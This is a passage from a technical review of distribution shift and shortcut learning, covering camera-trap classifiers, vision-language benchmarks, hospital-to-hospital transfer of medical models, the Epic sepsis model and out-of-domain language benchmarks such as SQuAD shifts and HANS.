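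The zero-shot rows help answer a question left open by the 2018 experiment, whether the pictures from the new locations were simply harder. CLIP had no training on either group of cameras in this comparison, yet it scored 4.5 points lower on the trans pictures. BioCLIP scored 6.6 points lower. The trans pictures therefore seem somewhat harder, or contain more of the species these models often misidentify. WildCLIP's accuracy is much higher, so applying this result to it requires an assumption. If the difference in difficulty is the same size on the probit scale, it would account for about 2 points of WildCLIP's 7.2-point gap based on CLIP's scores, and nearly 5 based on BioCLIP's. This rough estimate suggests that greater difficulty explains part of the camera-trap gap and training at other locations explains the rest.

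### A British test with some familiar pictures in it

In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) asked whether a small team could adapt an open model to one country. He used one graphics processor to fine-tune DeepFaune, a European classifier, on 42,719 cropped pictures of 28 British classes. The test pictures came from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project that had collected them separately from his training archive.

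Even so, 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate test pictures (4.8%) were exact copies of pictures in the archive. Fergus removed every sequence that contained one, which left 20,212 pictures. His archive had about 48,000 files, so he could compare them all. His check would still have missed resized copies, and the test set probably still contained other pictures from the same cameras. Even in a small project, test environments can evidently end up in the training data without anyone noticing. When a model is trained on web-scale data, an outsider often cannot check whether this has happened.

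The main result depends on whether broader labels count as correct. The adapted model named the exact species, or correctly reported an empty picture, in 88.8% of cases. The latest DeepFaune release scored 56.5%, and SpeciesNet, Google's global classifier, scored 59.0%. But DeepFaune labels every squirrel "squirrel" and sorts birds into broad groups. When Fergus accepted these broader labels, DeepFaune rose to 91.4%, while the adapted model stayed at 88.8%. Nearly all of DeepFaune's apparent errors therefore came from its broader labels. When he applied the same fine-tuning to the newer network behind that DeepFaune release, the adapted model reached 90.6%, 0.8 points behind DeepFaune.

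On the 1,850 pictures from contributors with no overlap, the three DeepFaune-based models all scored between 89.9% and 90.6%. Fine-tuning therefore provided finer labels for Britain but no measurable gain in recognising animals at new sites. The finer labels matter because British law protects red squirrels and treats grey ones as invasive. However, the test provides little evidence of how well the models distinguish the two, because it contains only three pictures of red squirrels, all from one sequence.

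Training on a tenth of the pictures, about 150 per class, gave similar accuracy on MammalWeb to training on all of them. Beery and colleagues found in 2018 that more pictures from the same cameras barely helped recognition at new cameras. Pretraining has not changed that, but it lets a model learn much more from the first 150 pictures of each class. Fergus also trained the network in an order that protects pretrained features, starting with the new last layer and then training only the final part of the network, at a low learning rate.

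A companion paper, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, reports a wider margin in Africa. On 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which had supplied training data, a regional model named 90.1% of animals correctly and SpeciesNet 53.0%. SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of the pictures and mostly gave a broader group in the rest. When it did name a species, it was therefore right about 93% of the time. Regional training data was not enough by itself, since two single-step detectors trained on the same data as the regional model scored only about 55%, largely because they failed to find an animal in a quarter of the pictures.

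High scores on familiar cameras remain common in camera-trap research. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report a mean average precision of 0.984 for a British detector. They state that the test pictures came from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training pictures, and they leave testing at new sites to later work.

### Objects that do not fit the scene

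Vision-language models such as GPT-4o take a picture and a question and answer in words. Their makers rarely publish the training data, so benchmark designers cannot choose pictures by checking what the data lacks. For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead choose pictures by how other models respond to them.

One benchmark takes photographs of everyday scenes and city streets and uses CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each labelled object matches its picture. An object counts as out-of-distribution if its match is weak or another label matches better. The hard set contains cases that both models flag, such as an object at the edge of a scene or in an unusual form. The tested models answer two questions, whether the picture contains the object and whether it doesn't, so guessing scores 50%.

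| Model | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 65.1% | 26.8 |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 63.5% | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 66.3% | 26.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 58.5% | 33.2 |

GPT-4o made more than four times as many errors on the hard cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on them to 73.5% but reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases to 78.1%.

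Lin and colleagues selected objects for OODBench because they were difficult for two models, so "out-of-distribution" here doesn't mean a new camera or hospital. The street photographs are hardly an unseen environment, and a small object in a cluttered street would be harder to spot even for a model trained on many such scenes. The choice of the two selecting models matters little, since replacing them changed accuracy by at most about two points in tests with four models. OODBench is therefore good evidence that vision-language models tend to fail on the same objects, but weak evidence of how they would perform in a new place.

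### SpuriVerse: 124 misleading cues

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for the vision-language counterpart of the cow on the beach. In one of their examples, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining. They found such cases in five steps:

1. Collect the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly, out of 55,911 about real pictures.
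2. Ask GPT-4o which errors a misleading cue might explain, and have people check its suggestions. This left 194.
3. Write two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
4. Generate ten pictures from each description.
5. Keep the question if at least one of three models was 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the cue. This left 124.

The fourth and fifth steps provide a comparison in which the cue is meant to be the main change, something real photographs usually don't offer. But with only ten pictures, a model with a 50% chance of being right on each would meet the 30-point threshold by luck 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would do so 35% of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, chance probably explains only a minority of the passes.

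| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o scores low on the original questions because Yang and colleagues picked questions it had failed. This selection also lowers the scores of any model that makes similar mistakes. But all 15 tested models did worse than guessing, which shows that many of the same cues mislead them. The generated pictures give a fairer measure, and o3 still scored 35 points lower on them than on ordinary questions, though the ordinary questions were different and perhaps easier.

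Neither benchmark covers models released after the first half of 2025. Newer models may do much better, so neither set of results should be taken to describe what current models can recognize.

The fine-tuning experiment will probably stay relevant for longer. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures containing some of the misleading cues, then tested it on cues left out of the training pictures. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to ignore distractions in general, and that it had previously relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions.

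The model may instead have learned to distrust the obvious answer, because the answer suggested by the most striking cue was wrong in every training example. Such a model would do well on new misleading cues and badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. When ordinary questions made up half of the training mixture, the two scores were 64.8% and 74.5%, which fits either explanation. Questions in which a striking cue points to the correct answer could distinguish between the explanations, because a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should still get those right.

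## Medicine: hospitals as unseen environments

Medical data can be grouped by hospital, just as wildlife photos can be grouped by camera trap, so researchers can train a model on some hospitals and test it on others. Medical researchers call performance on new data from the training hospitals internal and performance on data from other hospitals external, which correspond to ID and OOD performance. A hospital that buys a model needs to know its external performance, because the hospital's own patients were probably not in the training data.

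Hospitals are a messier test than camera traps because they usually meet only two of the four conditions that made the 2018 test clean. The environments have names, and researchers can keep a test hospital out of training, but the mix of diseases and the meaning of the labels differ between hospitals. Scanners differ too, and all three tend to change together. For example, whether a faint shadow on an X-ray counts as pneumonia depends partly on who writes the report.

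### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

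They scored it by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training hospitals | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
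| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The AUC of the network trained at NIH fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the AUC of the one trained at Mount Sinai fell by 0.085 at NIH. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

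Zech and colleagues trained a network at each of the two large hospitals, so the table contains the control that the 2018 camera-trap experiment lacked. On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the network trained there scored 0.802 and the one trained at NIH scored 0.695. The loss from training elsewhere was therefore 0.107, about twice the 0.055 given by the usual comparison of one network's scores at the two hospitals. On NIH's X-rays, the loss was only 0.033, while the usual comparison gives 0.085. The usual comparison is wrong by 0.052 in both cases because NIH's X-rays were harder to classify even for a network trained on them. The control is imperfect, since NIH supplied 1,353 X-rays with pneumonia and Mount Sinai 14,515. Some of the NIH network's loss at Mount Sinai may come from being trained on few examples of the disease.

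### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospitals, NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals pooled together, but only 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai ones.

The pooled score is higher because telling the hospitals apart also raises it. Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was 34.2% and NIH's was 1.2%, so about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same score, higher than the one it gives every NIH X-ray. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and get the same score, which counts as half correct. The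 rule's AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

A network can follow this rule only if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from, and this turned out to be easy. A network trained to do this correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But removing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because most parts of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

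Even a single hospital may contain several environments. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images by hand afterwards.

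To test whether networks exploit such differences, they drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, new X-rays from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
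| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The five networks rank in the opposite order in Indiana, so a developer who chose the one with the highest internal score would have chosen the worst of them for a new hospital. This is the reverse of accuracy on the line, although the internal scores come from different test sets, each with its own pair of pneumonia rates. The rise in the internal scores is far too large to be chance. The fall in Indiana is less certain, again because there were only 39 cases.

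This is the medical equivalent of a camera-trap classifier that predicts "rabbit" at one camera and "coyote" at another. The evidence here is stronger than for camera traps, because Zech and colleagues changed the class mix while keeping the hospitals the same.

### Tumour tissue from five hospitals

Camelyon17, one of the ten WILDS datasets, avoids the problem of unequal disease rates by balancing both the training and the test sets between tumour and normal tissue. The task is to detect breast cancer in microscope images of small patches of lymph node from five hospitals.

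With ordinary training (ERM), accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one. The gap is 22.9 points, and the error rate was more than four times as high at the new hospital. An unequal class mix cannot explain the gap. But Koh and colleagues measured the in-distribution score (93.2%) on slides from the training hospitals, so the new hospital's slides might simply be harder to classify.

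The scores also vary greatly between training runs. At the new hospital the standard deviation was 6.4 points, so two runs that differed only in random factors, such as the network's initial weights, would end up about 7 points apart on average.

A likely reason is that the training data do not determine which cue the network should use. Laboratories dye tissue to make cells visible, and hospitals' slides seem to differ mainly in this staining. Suppose that crowded cell nuclei and a certain shade of purple each identify tumours in 95% of patches from the training hospitals. A network then comes to rely on one cue or the other by chance, and its score shows which only when it is tested at a new hospital with a paler stain.

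This can't be the whole explanation, because scores at the training hospitals would then be stable, but their standard deviation was 5.2 points. The way Koh and colleagues selected networks may be partly responsible. They kept the version of each network that did best on a separate validation hospital, and that version won't necessarily do well at the training hospitals.

The variation between runs makes comparisons between methods unreliable, and training each method only once could have produced almost any ranking. At the new hospital, Group DRO scored 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points. All three averaged below ordinary training, but only CORAL's shortfall is larger than the normal variation between runs.

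### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from an online collection assembled from figures in scientific publications and other web sources. The 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from the NIH, so any systematic difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly.

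On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the network lost half of its predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because all the X-rays came from one region. This second network also did well on new X-rays from its own sources and poorly on those from other sources. The Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 still came from separate collections, made at different times.

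They then edited X-rays to see what the network responded to. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the markers for left and right, and the patient's shoulders, which sat higher in the pictures of infected patients. Moving the shoulders of an uninfected patient to the top corners raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 6.57, multiplying the odds by about 700. Swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient moved both predictions towards the wrong answer. Moving random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Because the edits left the lungs unchanged, they show directly that the network uses irrelevant features. But they were made to individual example pictures, so they don't establish how often a marker determines the diagnosis.

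DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the drop occurred because the network had learned real signs of COVID-19 that many of the infected Spanish patients did not have. This was possible because pictures in publications tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs can look normal. The drop remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. It also remained with simpler networks.

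Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, so the external score may be too high. For example, a network can still recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital, and if more men than women there have COVID-19, this raises its score without any evidence from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. They measured the half that disappeared, but not how much of the rest came from shortcuts that both sources share.

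How people assemble the data seems to matter a lot. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is reassuring only about those two shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists patient positioning and text annotations among the shortcuts that models learn, and notes that adding data does not necessarily help.

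### Special training methods on clinical data

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) used X-rays and intensive care records to compare ordinary training with seven alternatives, including Group DRO, IRM and CORAL.

For the intensive care task, a model used data from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Zhang and colleagues trained on three regions of the United States and tested on the South. For the X-ray tasks, they trained on two American collections and tested on a Spanish one. The table gives AUCs for models chosen with data from the training environments.

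| Task | Trained in the test environment | Ordinary training elsewhere | Best alternative | Worst alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Eight X-ray findings | 0.894 | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.841 | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.600 |

The model trained on the other regions did slightly better in the South than one trained on the South itself, perhaps because it had more patients to learn from. The South was therefore not a useful example of an unseen environment. A new region does not always bring a distribution shift, and we cannot tell from this task whether the alternatives handle one.

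Models trained elsewhere did score lower on the Spanish X-rays, by 0.032 for the eight findings and 0.123 for pneumonia alone. CORAL recovered 0.038 of the loss on pneumonia. But one lead of this size among seven alternatives could well be luck, since the scores for ordinary training varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.053. The methods also had only two training collections, and so a single pair of environments to compare.

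The alternatives did better than ordinary training on some shifts that Zhang and colleagues created. In one, they gave the intensive care model an extra feature that agreed with the correct answer 100%, 90% and 80% of the time in the three training regions, but 10% in the South. Ordinary training scored 0.305, worse than guessing, and the best alternative scored 0.400. Both are far below the 0.879 that ordinary training reached without the extra feature.

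The way Zhang and colleagues chose the final model affected the results more than the training method did. When they used a validation environment in which the extra feature was uninformative, the score for ordinary training rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best alternative, IRM, reached 0.733. DomainBed had shown the same sensitivity to model selection on Colored MNIST. A hospital group that can set aside one unusual hospital for choosing models may therefore gain more from doing so than from using a special training method. In this experiment, however, Zhang and colleagues had designed the validation environment to lie between the training and test environments.

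They also created a link between sex and death in the data. In the training regions, 60% to 80% of the men and 5% to 15% of the women died, compared with 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the South. No method clearly beat ordinary training. Including each patient's sex as an input reduced the AUC of ordinary training from 0.766 to 0.652, because the model could then use the misleading link directly.

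### A sepsis alarm in daily use

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the software company Epic Systems, works on patient records instead of images. Every 15 minutes, it calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which the organs are damaged. Hundreds of American hospitals have used it. *University of Michigan's Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of the original version by Karandeep Singh and his colleagues on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh's team found 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the alarms were right.

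The drop of 0.13 to 0.20 combines the effects of a new hospital, a new definition of sepsis and a stricter rule about timing, so it doesn't show how much the new hospital alone mattered. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of the US health authorities and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

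Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, removed one of these differences by applying a single definition of sepsis at four health systems, in 227,091 hospital visits. The original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better everywhere:

| Health system | AUC, new version | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases |
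|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 38.9% | 14 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 44.2% | 29 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 71.5% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60.3% | 35 |

Each health system had fine-tuned the new version on its own past patients, so these scores do not measure how well it works in unseen hospitals. The closest camera-trap comparison is StreamTrap, in which models learn from a camera's earlier pictures. Wong and colleagues could not say how well the new version works without local fine-tuning, so the improvement may come from the new model, the local data or both.

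Scores probably varied between health systems partly because some had harder cases. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict, and it made up more of the cases in Michigan and Oregon, where the scores were lowest. The thresholds are a more practical problem, because a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many cases that a threshold of 14 catches. Confidence thresholds for camera-trap pictures transferred just as poorly between regions of Japan.

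The unit of scoring can affect a model's AUC more than the hospital does. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they counted each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. This difference of 0.24, for the same model and patients, is larger than the one between Epic's figures and Michigan's. A hospital comparing its own result with a seller's figure has to check that both used the same unit.

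### When hospitals disagree about the label

As with camera traps, medical models often do worse in new environments and use signs of where a picture was taken, and special training methods give no consistent gain over ordinary training. The size of the drop on camera traps does not predict the drop in medicine, which ranges from none in intensive care to a fourfold increase in errors on tumour tissue. The imaging scores are for networks from 2018 to 2021, and newer ones may do better.

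The comparison with camera traps is weakest where hospitals label the same findings differently, a problem called concept shift. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia, even as a possibility. The labels from NIH and Indiana were stricter. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients definitely have pneumonia, 15 possibly have it and 75 do not. A model that has perfectly learned the looser rule flags 25 patients. At a hospital with the stricter rule, 15 of those count as errors, so accuracy falls from 100% to 85% even though the X-rays resemble those the model was trained on.

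Training a second model at the new hospital, the usual control for difficulty, does not correct for differences in labelling, because that model also learns the new hospital's labelling rule. The 0.123 that Zhang and colleagues measured for pneumonia may therefore owe a good deal to differences in how hospitals define pneumonia. The same problem affects OODSelect's chest X-rays. Even a shared definition may not remove it. The definition that Wong and colleagues used counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics, and hospitals differ in how readily their clinicians order them.

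Accuracy can fall even without any such disagreement. In RxRx1, another WILDS dataset, a model classifies microscope images of cells by the genetic treatment the cells received. The experimenters applied the treatments, so the labels mean the same in every batch of experiments, and each training batch contains every treatment. Accuracy on new batches was 29.9%, against 39.8% when the training data included images from those batches. This 9.9-point gap may overstate the effect of new batches, because the added training images showed other parts of the same wells as the test images.

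The equivalent for hospitals would be for one group of radiologists to label X-rays from every hospital by the same rule. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar when they relabelled the Spanish patients, which makes their evidence for shortcuts stronger than a drop in the score alone would be.

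## Does the problem carry over to language?

In medical benchmarks, one group of people rarely labels the data from every hospital by the same rule. This is easier to arrange for text, because most adults can answer questions about a newspaper article or a product review. When researchers arranged this in 2020, language models lost between 4 and 17 points on new sources of text. But texts have no equivalent of a camera's identity number, and a recent language model's training data may include text from most of the sources a benchmark could hold out.

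### What is an environment in text?

Camera-trap pictures can be grouped by location, but a product review has an author, a website, a topic and a date, and any of these could define an environment. The choice affects the result. In the Amazon task in WILDS, a model predicts star ratings for reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews. Other ways of splitting reviews had produced little or no drop in performance. In CivilComments, a model labels online comments as toxic or not, and the environments are defined by the groups a comment mentions, such as followers of a religion. All of these groups occur in training, so CivilComments tests a subpopulation shift.

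In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) point out that text has no explicit list of features by which to compare two collections, so every measure of the distance between them is a proxy. They add that earlier evaluations mostly assumed a shift without measuring it. For example, *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two test datasets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests.

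Labels can also change meaning between environments. One group of annotators may label a crude joke between friends as toxic when another group would not. One Amazon reviewer may give four stars to a kettle that "does the job", and another may give five. A model given only the words can't predict both ratings correctly, however well it generalizes. The class mix is easier to control, because researchers can select or write equal numbers of examples for each label.

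The hardest condition to check is that the test environments were absent from training. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tried two methods of detecting test data in the pretraining data of two model families, OPT and OLMo2. The results were mostly inconclusive, although they suggest that the models had not memorised the test sets outright. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching them was still harder than the researchers expected.

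### The same task with new passages

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) used a design similar to the camera-trap one. It tested models on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, where each answer is a stretch of words from the passage. The F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with a person's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

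They repeated the original procedure with passages of similar length from other Wikipedia articles, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and answers using the same instructions and interface. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new datasets. On the new Wikipedia passages, scores differed from the original scores by only 1.5 points on average, so repeating the procedure introduced little shift by itself. By contrast, most classifiers had lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2.

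To find out whether the other passages were simply harder, the researchers practised on 500 training examples and then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves.

| Source of the passages | Average drop for models, F1 points | Average drop for people, F1 points | Slope of new scores against old |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
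| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

If the drop for people measures the extra difficulty, about 11 points of the Reddit drop and 14 of the Amazon drop come from the models' unfamiliarity with the text. The comparison with people is a better control than most image benchmarks have, but a text can be harder for a model in ways that don't affect people. Training a second set of models on Reddit posts would have shown how much of the drop came from training on Wikipedia.

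The sources are identifiable and the answers follow one rule, so the test meets two of the four conditions well. The class mix has no exact equivalent, though reviews may prompt different kinds of questions than encyclopaedia articles do. The models learned the task from Wikipedia passages, but some, such as BERT, had also been pretrained on other text.

Miller and colleagues conclude that robustness had improved much less than scores on the SQuAD leaderboard, but their slopes suggest a less gloomy reading. A model that scored 10 points higher than another on SQuAD tended to score 13.6 points higher on Amazon reviews, so the gap between the two tests was 3.6 points smaller for the better model. Some narrowing is inevitable, because neither score can exceed 100. Still, these models' gains on Wikipedia did not come at the expense of accuracy on new sources.

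Pretraining probably contributed to this. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT and similar models with older designs, including ones that ignore word order, on seven datasets. The pretrained models lost substantially less performance under realistic distribution shifts. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, but more diverse pretraining data could help, as Fang and colleagues later found for CLIP.

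The advantage did not extend to noisy data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on such data and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than the older designs. They also tested a method of filtering training data that had improved generalization elsewhere, but it failed on noisy data. This doesn't contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, because noise in the data is a different problem from a new source of clean text.

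### Benchmarks assembled from existing datasets

Later benchmarks covered more tasks by combining existing datasets. BOSS, which Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, has five tasks, including detecting toxic comments and judging whether a review is positive. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large training dataset and three test datasets. GLUE-X, also from 2023, has 8 training and 16 test datasets, according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). Seegmiller and Preum cite GLUE-X for performance drops, often of around 20%.

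*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports two findings from BOSS. Models with better in-distribution performance also tended to be more robust on out-of-distribution data, and fine-tuning can improve the out-of-distribution robustness of models for a specific domain. The second finding differs from the camera-trap and CLIP experiments in which fine-tuning damaged performance in new environments. The results do not necessarily conflict, since a model that starts with little ability at a task has less to lose from fine-tuning.

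These benchmarks have the same weakness as VLCS, because separate datasets differ in their annotators, instructions and ways of collecting examples as well as in their sources. Miller and colleagues note that human F1 scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, another question-answering dataset, so a model that lost 10 points between the two might have no trouble with unfamiliar text. The drop is even harder to interpret for toxicity, where annotators disagree about the label itself.

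These results are now history. The models in them are far weaker than current ones, and the benchmarks have been public for years.

### Word overlap as a shortcut

A change of source may not reveal a shortcut that works in every source. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found such a case in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right just by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. With the same check, it would also accept "The judge paid the actor," which does not follow.

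McCoy and colleagues described three versions of this shortcut and counted how often each gave the right answer in MNLI, a standard training set for the task.

| Shortcut: accept the hypothesis if it is | Example where it fails | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
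| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The last two shortcuts are right in about 95% of the cases where they apply, the same share as cows on grass in the invented example at the start. Even the 261 exceptions to the first shortcut are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model could keep the shortcut and add a separate rule for "not".

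MNLI covers several genres of writing, but McCoy and colleagues suspect that exceptions to the shortcut are rare in all of them because of how crowdworkers write sentence pairs. If so, neither holding out one genre for testing nor training on patterns common to all genres would expose the shortcut. The relevant environment is the procedure that produced the examples, which is the same for the whole dataset.

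To expose the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS, from templates they wrote. The shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them. They tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. All four were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but when it failed, most scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

BERT did somewhat better than the other models, but unevenly. It correctly judged 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and none of the pairs that swapped subject and object. Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced the problem.

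Like Colored MNIST, HANS does not show how many errors the shortcut causes in ordinary use, where people rarely use sentences such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker."

### Does success on one new test set predict success on another?

Boglioni and colleagues returned to the inference task with newer models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from MNLI or from SNLI, a similar dataset, and tested it on seven other datasets. The table shows average accuracy over three runs for the largest model of each family after training on 128 examples from SNLI. Guessing scores 50% on every test.

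| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models are less than 2 points apart on familiar data, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS. If a researcher tested them on only one of these two datasets, the choice of dataset would determine which model looked better. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, so OPT's failure there may be another case of the word-overlap shortcut.

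The smaller models' HANS scores, between 51% and 62%, don't show whether the models follow the shortcut or haven't learned the task, because a model that always accepts the hypothesis scores 50% on HANS, and so does one that guesses. Of these models, OLMo2 13B probably hasn't learned the task, since it scored only 61.2% on MNLI even after training on it.

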